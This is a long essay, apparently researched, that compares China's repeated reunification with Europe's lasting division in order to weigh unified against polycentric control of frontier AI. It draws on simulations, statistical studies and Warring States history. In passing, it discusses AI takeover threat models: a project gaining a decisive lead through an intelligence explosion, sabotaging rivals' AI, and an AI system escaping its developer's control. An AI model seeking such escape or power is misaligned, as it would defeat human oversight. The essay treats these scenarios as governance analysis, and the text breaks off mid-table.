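# Unified or divided control of frontier AI: what the histories of China and Europe show

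## What would it mean to put frontier AI under one authority, and why look to empires?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. As of December 2026, a few competing companies do most of that work. Some people want a single authority to take it over, whether one government, a group of allied governments or the United Nations. Others want to keep the developers separate because they think nobody should hold that much power alone. The dispute is about safety and permanence, since whoever controls very powerful AI might keep that control for a very long time.

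Direct evidence is scarce because the AI that most worries both sides does not exist yet, but history offers an indirect comparison. After the Roman Empire fell in the west, Europe stayed divided among rival states, while one dynasty after another reunified China. Historians and economists have used that contrast to explain differences in innovation, dissent, war and collapse, and some writers on AI now draw on it.

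### The terms

Under *unified control*, one authority, national or international, decides how people develop and use frontier AI. Under *polycentric control*, several independent decision-makers develop it, and none can command the others. Which term applies depends on the area considered. If the United States merged all its AI companies into one project, control would be unified within the country but still polycentric worldwide, because Chinese developers would continue their own work.

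Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some writers use a stricter definition. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan by the research organisation Forethought for a joint project of democracies, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who do them now, however expert.

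The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for the extreme case of unity. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The idea is broader than world government. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, but so would a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

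A single AI project might become a singleton, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how. The project's board first decides what values and instructions the first AGI follows. If AI systems then take over the work of improving AI, each advance may speed up the next, which researchers call an *intelligence explosion*. The project could end up with a *decisive lead*, an advantage large enough to impose its will on all rivals, and so become the world's government without anyone having voted for it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its own government could seize it. The likelihood of this scenario depends on how fast, how long and how concentrated the explosion would be, which nobody knows.

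*Lock-in* means that some values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every internal challenge. No emperor had such technology. Neither Rome nor imperial China was a singleton by this definition, since Rome never subdued Persia, and invaders from beyond the northern frontier conquered all of China twice. The two empires are examples of unified control over a large region, with other powers still outside it.

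### Who builds frontier AI now

Three American companies lead frontier AI. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index of general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 18 November, a new Google DeepMind model stood third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, mainly from the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that, as of 3 December, a closed model had first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days earlier. He counted only publicly available models, so the leaders' real advantage may be larger. The US government has so far relied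 mostly on voluntary promises, chiefly a September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarizing the agreement as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force and has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

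By the definitions above this is polycentric control, both inside the United States and between it and China. The proposals for changing it, or for leaving it alone, fall roughly on a scale from the most divided arrangement to the most unified:

1. Companies compete freely under ordinary law. Adam Thierer comes near this end in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Every major technological revolution, he observes, brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs.
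2. Companies compete under rules made for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve AI.
3. One government runs a single national project. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, made the case for public ownership on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.
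4. A coalition of states runs one project and forbids frontier training outside it. Forethought's plan is of this kind, with the United States holding just over half the votes.
5. The United Nations runs a worldwide monopoly. Forethought considers this more legitimate than a coalition of democracies but harder to achieve, and exposed to stalemate in the Security Council.

The second point on the scale is more complicated than it looks. A government that can halt any training run on its territory already has much of the control a single authority would have, even if five companies own the computers, so counting developers is not enough to determine who is in charge.

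### Two regions, two patterns

About two thousand years ago, Rome and Han China, at opposite ends of Eurasia, were much alike. Each ruled a huge territory with professional officials and a standing army, funded by taxes. The economist Mark Koyama points out that they were becoming more alike in the first centuries AD. Both later collapsed, and in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021) he traces the divergence between Europe and China to the fact that only China's empire was restored.

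| Period | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 5th century–221 BC | Warring States: seven major kingdoms fight for supremacy | Rome grows from a city into the ruler of Italy |
| 221 BC | The kingdom of Qin conquers its last rival and founds the first empire | Rome and Carthage are between their first and second wars |
| 202 BC–AD 220 | Han dynasty | Rome conquers the Mediterranean and much of western Europe |
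| 220–589 | Division, apart from a short reunification under the Jin dynasty from 280 | The western empire ends in 476; from 533 the eastern emperor Justinian retakes North Africa and Italy, but his successors soon lose most of Italy |
| 589–907 | The Sui dynasty reunifies China in 589; the Tang follows in 618 | Arab armies take most of Spain from 711; the Frankish king Charlemagne becomes emperor in 800, and his grandsons split his realm in 843 |
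| 907–1279 | Division again, until the Song dynasty (founded 960) reunites most of the country; it loses the north in 1127 | German emperors claim Rome's title without Rome's power; Mongol armies reach central Europe in 1241 and withdraw |
| 1279–1912 | The Yuan, Ming (from 1368) and Qing (from 1644) dynasties rule in turn | The Habsburgs, the Ottomans, Louis XIV and Napoleon all fall short of mastery |

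In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel estimates that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people and that no power since has ruled more than about 20 percent. He examines seven occasions between the sixth and early nineteenth centuries when a new empire of Rome's size might conceivably have formed, and concludes that in each case much of history would have had to go differently to produce one. By the modern period, alliances formed against any state that came close. His explanation of why Europe differed from China includes geography, taxation and distance from the Eurasian steppe.

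"Unified China" is shorthand for a tendency toward unity. The table includes centuries of division, and for most of the Song period two or more sizeable states shared what is now China. The contrast with Europe still holds because in China someone always reunified the empire.

### From Montesquieu to Scheidel

The idea that Europe gained from its divisions predates the Industrial Revolution. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that Europe's geography fostered liberty by dividing the continent into middle-sized states, while the great plains of Asia favoured vast ones. A few years earlier, David Hume had written that nothing helps learning so much as a number of independent neighbours who trade with one another. He thought China's single language and law had let the authority of a teacher like Confucius spread everywhere unopposed. The economic historian Eric Jones revived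 the argument in *The European Miracle* (1981), where he treated the system of rival states as insurance against stagnation across the whole continent. Jared Diamond popularised it in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), arguing that one decision at the Chinese court could stop ocean voyages for the entire country.

Scheidel makes the most sweeping version of the argument. He seeks to explain the Great Divergence, the large gap in income and technology that opened between Western Europe and the rest of Eurasia, especially after about 1750. Scholars have attributed the gap to institutions, colonies, scientific culture, bourgeois values and constant war, among other things. Scheidel contends that it hardly matters which explanation is right, because all these causes depended on no single empire ruling Europe.

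That claim is about a necessary condition. Division could have been indispensable to the Industrial Revolution and still have been bad for most of the people who lived and died under it before 1750. Scheidel acknowledges that division did harm. In an interview for Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, he said that imperial monopolies brought peace and stability but tended to stifle experiment and dissent, and he described the Europe that replaced them as a violently competitive system.

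### The argument for several developers

Joined to Bostrom's worries about a singleton, the historical thesis yields an argument about AI:

1. Division encouraged innovation. Rulers competed for useful people and techniques, and a ruler who turned them away fell behind neighbours who did not.
2. Division protected dissent. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory. The general name for this is *exit*: leaving one authority's reach for another's.
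3. Division limited the damage of any one failure. When one state ruined itself, the others were still standing.
4. Division prevented lock-in. No ruler could fix one set of beliefs or institutions for the whole continent.
5. AI development resembles this in the relevant ways. Developers compete, researchers can leave one for another, and one company's errors or bad values need not become everyone's.
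6. So several developers of frontier AI are better than one.

Bostrom supplies the mechanism behind the third and fourth steps. A badly run state in a world of many states may lose ground to its competitors, or suffer invasion. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can seep in, and the example of happier neighbours can inspire reform. In a bad singleton none of this works, because there is no neighbour. (He adds that a good one might keep a variety of societies inside itself on purpose.)

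The first four steps are claims about the past, and each could be true while the others are false. The argument depends most on the fifth step, which has the least support. The first step also raises a problem for AI that economic historians never had to face. They count faster innovation as a gain, but speed is part of what people fear about AI. Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, wants the whole field to slow down. If division does make AI progress faster, that may be a reason to want less division.

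### The argument for one authority

The opposing case starts from the same history and picks out other parts of it:

1. Rivalry brought Europe arms races and wars. A large empire, whatever its faults, could keep the peace over a wide area.
2. Rival AI developers race as well. Each fears that another will get ahead, so each is tempted to cut safety standards, and the result is a *race to the bottom*.
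3. AI failures may spread to everyone. A pathogen that someone designed with AI's help, or an AI system that escaped its developer's control, would not stop at a border. More developers would then mean more chances of a disaster that all of them share.
4. Rivalry may end with one winner anyway, and speed would then have decided who it was.
5. So one authority, with no rival to outrun and the power to slow down, is safer than several.

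The second step has support from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the risks worse. He also believes in a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. He has an obvious interest in that being true, since it is the justification for Anthropic's existence, but the effect could still be real. It is unclear how large either effect is, or how a merger would change the race that remained. A single Western project would end the race among Western companies but might well speed up the one with China. Partly for this reason, but mainly because of the risk of concentrated power, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argued against centralising. The organisation's 2026 plan tentatively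 favours a single project if several democracies control it. The two positions are compatible, because a coalition puts some checks on its strongest member that a purely American project would lack.

The two sides disagree most sharply about the third step in each list. A bankrupt or tyrannical kingdom in early modern Europe did most of its harm at home, and Bostrom's warning about keeping all the eggs in one basket depends on harm being contained in that way. If a failure under one authority harms everyone, dividing control among more authorities makes things worse. Some AI failures are probably local, such as a company training its models to favour its owners, but others plainly are not, so whether unified or divided control is safer may depend on the danger.

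The fourth step of the case for one authority has a precedent in China. The Warring States competed for talent, reformed their armies and governments under pressure from their neighbours, and listened to wandering philosophers of every school, much as admirers of European division would predict. After about 250 years of this competition, Qin conquered the other six kingdoms in under ten years.

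## Why did China reunify while Europe stayed divided?

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) compares China proper, the farmland south of the Great Wall, with a similarly sized area of Europe west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste. By its rough count, a single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800, while Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. The last figure is probably too low, because the Holy Roman Empire alone may have contained a thousand sovereign territories.

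China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from its first empire to its last by one tally that economists use, and for 1,418 by another. The total depends on how much territory a dynasty had to hold to be counted. On either tally, China was divided for at least a third of its imperial history. The puzzle is why it repeatedly reunified while Europe stayed divided.

The two leading explanations are geographical, one about mountains and farmland and the other about mounted nomads. Koyama and his fellow economist Tuan-Hwee Sng helped build the main model of each, so agreement between the two models is weaker confirmation than it would be if unconnected researchers had built them.

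### Mountains and farmland

Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and a jagged coastline broke Europe into separate homelands, while China had a smooth coast and a heartland that two long rivers tied together. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, turned this into a simulation, which let them take the mountains away and see what happened. It works like this:

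1. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each cell has scores for ruggedness, heat and cold, and another for the calories its best native cereal could yield. China takes up 1,415 cells and western Europe 1,285.
2. In 1000 BCE every cell is an independent state.
3. In each five-year period a cell may clash with one neighbour. The chance rises with the cell's productivity, on the theory that rich land tempts invaders, and the most productive cell of all has a clash every time. Clashes across the sea are rarer, and impossible beyond about 330 kilometres.
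4. If two different states own the clashing cells, they go to war. Either may win, or neither.
5. The winner annexes the one contested cell and leaves the loser the rest of its territory.
6. Cells on a border may secede, especially where the terrain is difficult and the state has a long frontier to watch.
7. The process runs for 500 periods, to AD 1500. Because wars and secessions are partly random, the economists ran it 30 times.

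A formula called a contest function decides the wars. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{Y_i}{Y_i + Y_j} \times \frac{1}{1 + B}$$

where *Y* is the total productivity of all the cells a state owns and *B* measures the obstacles in the harder of the two contested cells. On easy ground *B* is zero, so two equal states each have an even chance. In country more rugged than nine-tenths of all cells, *B* is at least 2. At exactly 2, each of the equal states wins one war in six, and the remaining two-thirds end in stalemate. A state three times as productive as its opponent wins 75 percent of the time on easy ground but only 25 percent in those mountains. Since *Y* includes everything a state has already conquered, each victory makes the next one likelier. Obstacles slow that snowball down.

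Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unity with the Herfindahl index, which economists usually apply to market concentration. They squared each state's share of the region's cells and added the results. If one state holds half of a region and two others hold a quarter each, the index is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 0.375. The index is 1 when a single state holds everything and 0.2 when five states hold equal shares.

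In the simulations, China's average passes 0.5 after about 300 periods, or around AD 500, and approaches 1 by the end, while Europe's is still near 0.2 in 1500. The Qin unification came in 221 BC, some seven centuries before the model's China is half consolidated by this measure. The economists respond that much of the south was then outside Chinese control, and that Yunnan, in the far south-west, joined the empire only in 1276.

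They then reran history without the obstacles, without the differences in farmland, and without both:

| | Farmland varies | All farmland equal |
|---|---|---|
| **With obstacles** | China unifies; Europe stays divided | Nearly the same |
| **Without obstacles** | China unifies first; Europe follows a few centuries later | Both unify at about the same pace |

They conclude that terrain is enough to produce the contrast but is not necessary, since farmland alone also leads China to unify first. This holds for the order in which the two regions unify, but farmland alone does not keep Europe divided. When the obstacles are removed from the model, an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquers the west, so Europe's lasting division in the model depends on them.

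China's crucial feature is the northern plain around the lower Yellow River, which is flat, fertile and close to the other productive lowlands. Whoever holds it has a larger *Y* than any rival. Europe's best land is scattered, and the Alps and Pyrenees separate some of it, so several medium-sized states grow at the same time and none gets far ahead.

Head starts make little difference. In one test the economists began from the real map of AD 250, when Rome still dominated Europe and China had just split into three kingdoms, and added random crises that could break states apart. Europe fragmented and China unified. The simulated Roman Empire never re-formed after it collapsed, while China reunified after every collapse. It was much harder to produce a Roman Empire in the first place. Neither a better Mediterranean climate nor a Roman military advantage was enough alone, and even both together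 produced empires that seldom extended beyond the Alps.

The model does worse outside Eurasia. Without adjustments, it predicts large empires in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues corrected this by delaying conquest in Africa, lowering tropical yields and letting maize spread slowly through the Americas. These changes are reasonable and leave the Eurasian results as they were, but having to add new causes where the model failed makes its success in Eurasia somewhat less convincing.

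### A threat from one side or from several

The steppe is a belt of grassland running from Manchuria to what is now Romania. For more than two thousand years its herders were among the most dangerous soldiers in the world. Nearly every man could fight on horseback, and a defeated army could ride away into open country with no towns to capture. China lay beside the steppe, and even Guangzhou, in the far south, is almost as near to it as Vienna is. Europe faced nomads too, but also Vikings from the north, and Arabs and later Ottomans from the south and south-east.

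Ko and colleagues argue that the direction of a threat matters as well as its size. Their model represents a continent as a line with taxpayers spread evenly along it. Invaders do damage at one end or both, and the damage decreases inland. Each government has one capital, and its army's strength falls with the square of the distance from there. Doubling the army quadruples its cost. A government that leaves too many people unprotected faces a revolution, and one whose army costs more than its taxes bring in cannot last.

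Suppose first that a severe threat comes only from the left end of the line. If two states share the line, the left-hand state must defend the frontier with half the continent's taxes while also arming against its neighbour, and it goes bankrupt as the threat grows. An empire could put its capital in the same place and fund the same army from twice the revenue. A severe one-sided threat therefore favours unity.

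When there are threats at both ends of the line, an empire ruled from the middle must send its armies half the length of the line to reach either one. Two states with capitals a quarter of the way in from each end need to send theirs only half as far. Because the strength an army loses grows with the square of the distance it travels, their armies lose only a quarter as much. Even a moderate threat can then make one empire more expensive than two states.

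This second result holds only if distance weakens armies a lot, as it did in the eleventh century. The Chinese scholar Shen Kuo estimated that a soldier with one porter to carry supplies could march for 18 days, and that a 31-day campaign required three porters per soldier. The condition is hard to meet for AI, because a company can run its models for customers on another continent almost as easily as for nearby ones. This reason for having several centres therefore has no obvious counterpart in AI.

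The locations of the capitals fit the theory well. Chang'an or Beijing, both near the northern frontier, was the capital for 1,187 of the 1,418 years that Ko and colleagues count as unified, although under the Han only about 4 percent of the population lived in the region around Chang'an. Roman emperors also moved away from Rome as the frontiers grew more dangerous, and Constantine built his new capital within reach of both the Danube and the eastern frontier. Charlemagne's heirs faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim raiders on different fronts, and their empire broke up.

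Ko and colleagues used Chinese records to test the link between nomadic attacks and unity statistically. For 203 decades between 220 BC and AD 1839, they recorded whether China was unified and how many times nomads attacked. The average was 2.5 attacks per decade. An extra attack went with a chance of unity that was 1.2 percentage points lower in the same decade, presumably because raids can bring governments down, but 2 points higher in the next. The net effect is under one point, but it builds up because unity tends to persist from decade to decade. If nomads attacked once more in every decade, the chance of unity would eventually be 6.3 points higher. A second method, which allows for unity affecting attacks too, gives 8.3 points.

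Most of the 6.3 points comes from the accumulation, which multiplies the immediate effect about eightfold, so the figure is sensitive to how persistent unity is. The estimate of persistence is 0.88, where 1 would mean that shocks never fade. With the same attacks, the figure would be about 5 points if persistence were 0.85 and about 9.5 if it were 0.92.

Past attacks help to predict unity even after allowing for whether China was already united, which economists call Granger causation. This doesn't prove that attacks caused unity, because something else could drive both. Drought, for example, pushed hungry herders south and might also have reshaped Chinese politics by ruining harvests. Adding droughts, floods and temperature to the equation barely changed the result. Ko and colleagues also tried using droughts and floods as a natural experiment, to isolate the attacks that weather had caused.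 The estimate rose to 20.4 points, but they advise caution because the method fails if weather affected unity in any other way.

This is decent evidence that nomadic pressure helped to unify China, but much weaker evidence for the larger theory about the direction of threats. The great invasions of China always came from the north, so Chinese data cannot show what threats from several sides would have done. Data on the number of European states exist only at intervals of a century, which is too coarse for an equivalent test. The best European evidence is a study by the economist Murat Iyigun, cited by Ko and colleagues. It found that between 1410 and 1700, when the Ottomans threatened eastern Europe from the south-east, the states there fought one another less and there was some consolidation.

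### How division and unity entrenched themselves

External threats explain only part of the difference. By the twelfth century the Vikings and Magyars had stopped coming and the Muslim threat had receded, yet the number of European states kept rising. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explain this or why China's periods of disunity became so much shorter in the second millennium. Scheidel's work helps here because he treats division as self-reinforcing.

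He spends little time on why Rome fell. Every empire falls eventually, and scholars have suggested more than 200 contributing causes for Rome's fall, according to *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. He is more interested in the seven later occasions when a second Rome might have formed. He judges these, and Rome's own rise, through counterfactuals, or "what if" histories. In each one, he changes as little of the real past as possible and does not let his argument rest on the knock-on effects of the change. An outcome was fragile if a small change would have altered it, and robust if only wholesale rewriting of the past would have done so.

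By this test, Rome's rise was fragile at first but robust later. If Alexander the Great had marched west, he might have upset the balance of power in Italy before Rome could dominate it. A century later, even Hannibal had little chance, because Rome could replace lost armies faster than its enemies could destroy them. Koyama estimates that the Republic mobilised 5 to 8 percent of its whole population, while settled farming societies normally managed less than 1 percent.

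None of the later candidates had that advantage. Justinian's reconquest in the sixth century was hampered by plague and new invasions, and he had far too few soldiers to hold western Europe. The Mongols could beat European armies in battle, but they needed about ten horses per man, and central and western Europe didn't have enough pasture. Koyama adds that even a complete Mongol victory would probably have left the unconquered remainder more fragmented than before. Charles V came closest in the sixteenth century, mainly through his ancestors' marriages and a run of dynastic luck, but he ruled his kingdoms separately and split them between his son and his brother.

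As the centuries passed, a would-be emperor also had more to overcome:

- **Taxes.** The Roman land tax gradually disappeared in the west. Without it rulers could not pay large armies, and they had to bargain with their nobles for support. In China each new dynasty could put a land tax back together.
- **The Church.** Popes played kings and emperors off against one another. Christianity did not require this, since the Byzantine emperors kept their church under control. The western Church grew independent because no strong ruler was there to stop it.
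- **City states.** Places like Venice and Genoa became rich enough to defend themselves. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that a belt of independent cities from southern England to northern Italy blocked the growth of large empires.
- **Examinations.** China chose its officials by examination, a system that weakened the great regional families who might have led breakaway states. Successive dynasties took centuries to perfect it, so it was a product of unity before it became a cause.

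Ko and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Church and the cities. They argue that outside threats helped to break Europe up before the eleventh century. This division allowed the Church and the cities to grow, and they kept Europe divided after the threats had gone.

Koyama admires Scheidel's book but calls its counterfactual method more of an art than a science, since there is no second Europe to compare with the real one. He also observes that Scheidel puts European history through much harder tests than Chinese history, and that nobody has yet worked out in similar detail what a permanently divided China would have looked like. Turchin (2020), a founder of the mathematical study of history, goes further in *The Great Escape*. He accepts Scheidel's main conclusions but thinks counterfactuals are worth doing only with explicit models. The simulation that starts in AD 250 uses such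 a model, and its results support Scheidel.

The two explanations do not fully agree. In the simulation, geography returns each region to its usual state, whatever the starting point. If institutions entrench themselves, an early accident can last for centuries because people build on it. The difference matters for AI because the present arrangement of a handful of competing companies is only a few years old. If AI has an equivalent of the northern plain, such as an early lead in computing power, control may concentrate whatever governments decide now. If entrenchment matters more, early choices about who builds frontier AI could be very hard to reverse.

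### Objections to the geography

The economic historian Philip Hoffman challenged the idea that fractured land kept Europe divided by pointing out that China is more mountainous. About 33 percent of China proper lies above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 percent of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that the location of the mountains is what matters. China's are mostly in the south and west, away from the northern plain, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from the rest of Europe. Their simulation supports this, since it includes all of China's mountains and China still unifies.

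Turchin doubts the fractured-land explanation. He points out that Europe north of the Alps is flat from Bordeaux to Russia, and that armies have crossed that plain many times without creating a lasting empire. Seas can also connect regions, as when Rome imported grain from Egypt and North Africa. And rulers unified China most often from the region around Xi'an (the modern name of Chang'an), which lies behind mountains. In an early version of the fractured-land simulation, only 1 of 49 starting points for unification was near Xi'an. Turchin considered this a serious failure, and a sign that the steppe explains more than the terrain does.

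The 2023 version answers part of this. Once the economists added the steppe and the rich, easily worked soils of the north-west, the area around Xi'an became one of the starting points. They also concede something to Turchin by bringing his favoured cause, the steppe, into a rival model. He thinks that large nomadic confederations and large farming states provoked each other into growing, which would explain why the biggest empires cluster along the edge of the steppe.

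In *Geography and Chinese History*, on The Scholar's Stage, the essayist Tanner Greer raises the related objection that China often broke apart along natural barriers. After the Han collapsed, one kingdom held the north, one the mountain-ringed Sichuan basin and one the lands behind the Yangtze. Greer concludes that China unified in spite of its geography. Two studies of travel networks lend him some support. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) modelled the Roman and Chinese networks and removed every link that took more than a day to travel. The Roman network kept a large connected core, thanks to the sea, while the Chinese one broke into fragments of 20 places or fewer. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Collapse and Fragmentation* (2026) finds that the mountains between the three kingdoms were not decisive at first and became frontiers only after 184, when they grew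 harder to cross as Han rule broke down.

So barriers matter more when government is weak, and a strong government can reduce them. The Grand Canal, which joined the Yangtze to the north, is the best example. Greer and Turchin both point out that unity made the canal possible and that the canal then made the next unification easier. This is a problem for explanations that treat geography as fixed. It is less of a problem for the simulation, in which China tends to unify because it has a single dominant plain, however rugged the rest of the country is.

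Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist who compared the Warring States with early modern Europe, raises a more basic objection. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that she denies China was ever "destined" for unity and considers Europe's division highly contingent. They answer that their model builds chance into every war, and that a dominant state is "neither fluke nor destiny". But China became centralised in all 30 runs of their simulation, which is closer to destiny than their wording suggests. Luck affects when unity comes and where it starts in the simulation, but hardly ever whether it comes.

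The simulation cannot settle the disagreement either, because it leaves out strategy, which would have made the calculations unmanageable. Its states never form alliances, reform their armies or bribe a rival's ministers. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suspect that including strategy would widen the contrast, because Europe's middling states could combine against the strongest, while in China resisting the holder of the northern plain was so hopeless that weaker states did better to join it. Their account of China may be right about the third century, when the two southern kingdoms could hold out only until the north recovered, but it is less clearly right about the Warring States period, when several kingdoms might have won the long struggle.

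Everyone in this debate, including Hui, can accept that some conditions made unity more likely in China than in Europe. They disagree about how much more likely, and how far rulers could change the odds. Unlikely outcomes did occur, such as Rome's rule over most of Europe's people for centuries, which the simulation can barely reproduce even with help. In 154 BC seven Chinese kingdoms rebelled against the young Han dynasty, and Greer wonders whether China would exist as a single country had they won. He also suggests looking at the map in AD 500, when East Asia was more fragmented than Europe and Europe had the longer history of unified empire.

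## When does rivalry among several powers end with one winner?

Terrain cannot explain the timing of China's first unification. The northern plain was equally flat from 656 to 221 BC, but for most of that period every kingdom that tried to dominate the others failed. Hui, who disputes the idea that China was destined for unity, attributes the outcome to strategy in an article, *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004), and a book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (Hui, 2005).

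Her account begins with a balance of power that worked. The southern kingdom of Chu pushed north, and a coalition stopped it in 656 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overreached, and fell to a neighbour in 473 BC. Wei attacked two of its neighbours in the mid-fourth century BC, and Qi intervened and defeated it both times. After more than three centuries of failed bids, an observer in 340 BC could reasonably have concluded that no kingdom would ever conquer the rest.

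### How Qin broke the balance

Qin was then a poor western kingdom that had lost valuable land to Wei. In 356 BC its rulers began to rebuild the state. They replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, and set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached down to each household. They gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Soldiers who won received land and honours, and those who deserted faced torture or death. Wei and other states had already tried most of these reforms, but Qin carried them out more thoroughly.

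Hui counted the wars that involved at least one great power. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars before the reforms and 51 of the 95 after them. It won 47 of those 51. Alliances responded to only eight of the 51. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did it no lasting harm.

The other six kingdoms had an obvious interest in allying against Qin, and strategists at the time urged them to. One reason they seldom did is that they attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Another is that Qin did not look like the main danger. Qi was stronger until about 288 BC, and the most successful coalition of the period destroyed Qi's power in 284, which left Qin without an equal. Five years later Qin asked Zhao for a truce so that it could invade Chu safely. Zhao agreed, Chu lost the western half of its territory, and in 262 Qin attacked Zhao.

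Qin also used bribery and deception to divide its rivals. In 312 BC, when Chu and Qi were allies and each was stronger than Qin, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu broke the alliance but received only six *li*. Its furious king attacked Qin twice and lost badly, and Qi did not intervene. Stories like this come from later compilers who enjoyed a clever ruse and may have embroidered the details, but there is good evidence that Qin repeatedly made separate deals with its rivals.

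The other states might have saved themselves by copying Qin, and all of them had carried out some reforms. By 284, though, every one except Zhao had suffered crushing defeats, which left them less to spend on rebuilding. Qin also slaughtered defeated armies so that its enemies could not recover. By 257 it held about half the system's territory. Even then, a coalition under a single general defeated it in 247. Qin then bribed officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted his king's throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed. Hui considers unification more or less inevitable only from that point, 109 years after Qin's reforms began.

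### Why Rome won and Napoleon lost

Rome had an easier time because its neighbours were weaker. Koyama points out that it grew up on the edge of the ancient world, away from the main military powers. Two of those powers, the Greek-ruled kingdoms of Egypt and Syria, each depended on a core of about 36,000 well-trained soldiers, plus some 15,000 mercenaries, whom they could not easily replace, while Rome could lose an army and raise another. Rome made its victims into allies and gave them a share in the next war, which Koyama compares to how a criminal gang works. At sea it had only one serious opponent, Carthage, and struggled to defeat it.

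The Habsburgs and the kings of France fought for supremacy in Europe with worse methods than Qin's. According to Hui, they hired mercenaries, borrowed on ruinous terms and sold public offices. This raised large armies quickly but used up future revenue, so even a victorious king ended a war closer to bankruptcy. Wars often left borders roughly where they had been. Koyama notes that the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon also all provoked coordinated opposition.

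Napoleon came closest to repeating Qin's success. The French Revolution had abolished the sale of offices, introduced mass conscription and made taxation more uniform. By 1810, Napoleon dominated most of the continent. But France changed so suddenly that everyone could see the danger, whereas Qin had risen while a stronger Qi seemed the greater threat. Napoleon also depended on allies. They supplied half of the 600,000 men he led into Russia in 1812, and many changed sides when he lost. Qin had raised 600,000 men from its own subjects to invade Chu, although France probably had more people than all the Warring States combined. Britain could also borrow cheaply and pay France's allies to defect.

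Scholars disagree about whether coalitions or overexpansion defeated Napoleon, and Hui thinks neither would have been enough alone. Europe's survival as a system of states depended partly on would-be conquerors being bad at turning victories into strength, so it is weaker evidence for an automatic balance of power than it appears.

| | Did gains accumulate? | Could rivals copy? | Did rivals combine in time? |
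|---|---|---|---|
| **Rome** | Yes: defeated Italians supplied more soldiers | Hardly | No: Hannibal could not win over enough of Rome's allies |
| **Qin** | Yes: conquered land became taxpaying prefectures | At first, but most were too weak by 284 BC | No |
| **Habsburgs, Louis XIV** | Little: wars cost more than they brought in | Yes: all used similar methods | Yes |
| **Napoleon** | For about a decade | Yes: Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies | Yes, after many failures |

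There are too few cases to measure how much each condition matters, and the conditions affect one another. For example, Qin's rivals failed to unite against it while they could still have won, and after that they were too weak to copy Qin. Still, the table gives three things to look for in AI.

### Do gains in AI accumulate?

Money already accumulates to some extent, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more computers. An intelligence explosion would be a much stronger form of accumulation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or sabotage everyone else's AI projects. This is speculative, as Forethought acknowledges, but the underlying claim about leads is simple enough to work through.

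Let *x* stand for a developer's level of technology, and suppose that the leader starts at 1 and a follower at 0.9. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx$$

both grow by the same percentage in any period, so the follower is always 10 percent behind. Now suppose that growth depends on the square of the level:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - x_0 t}$$

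where *x*₀ is the starting level. The two then separate:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
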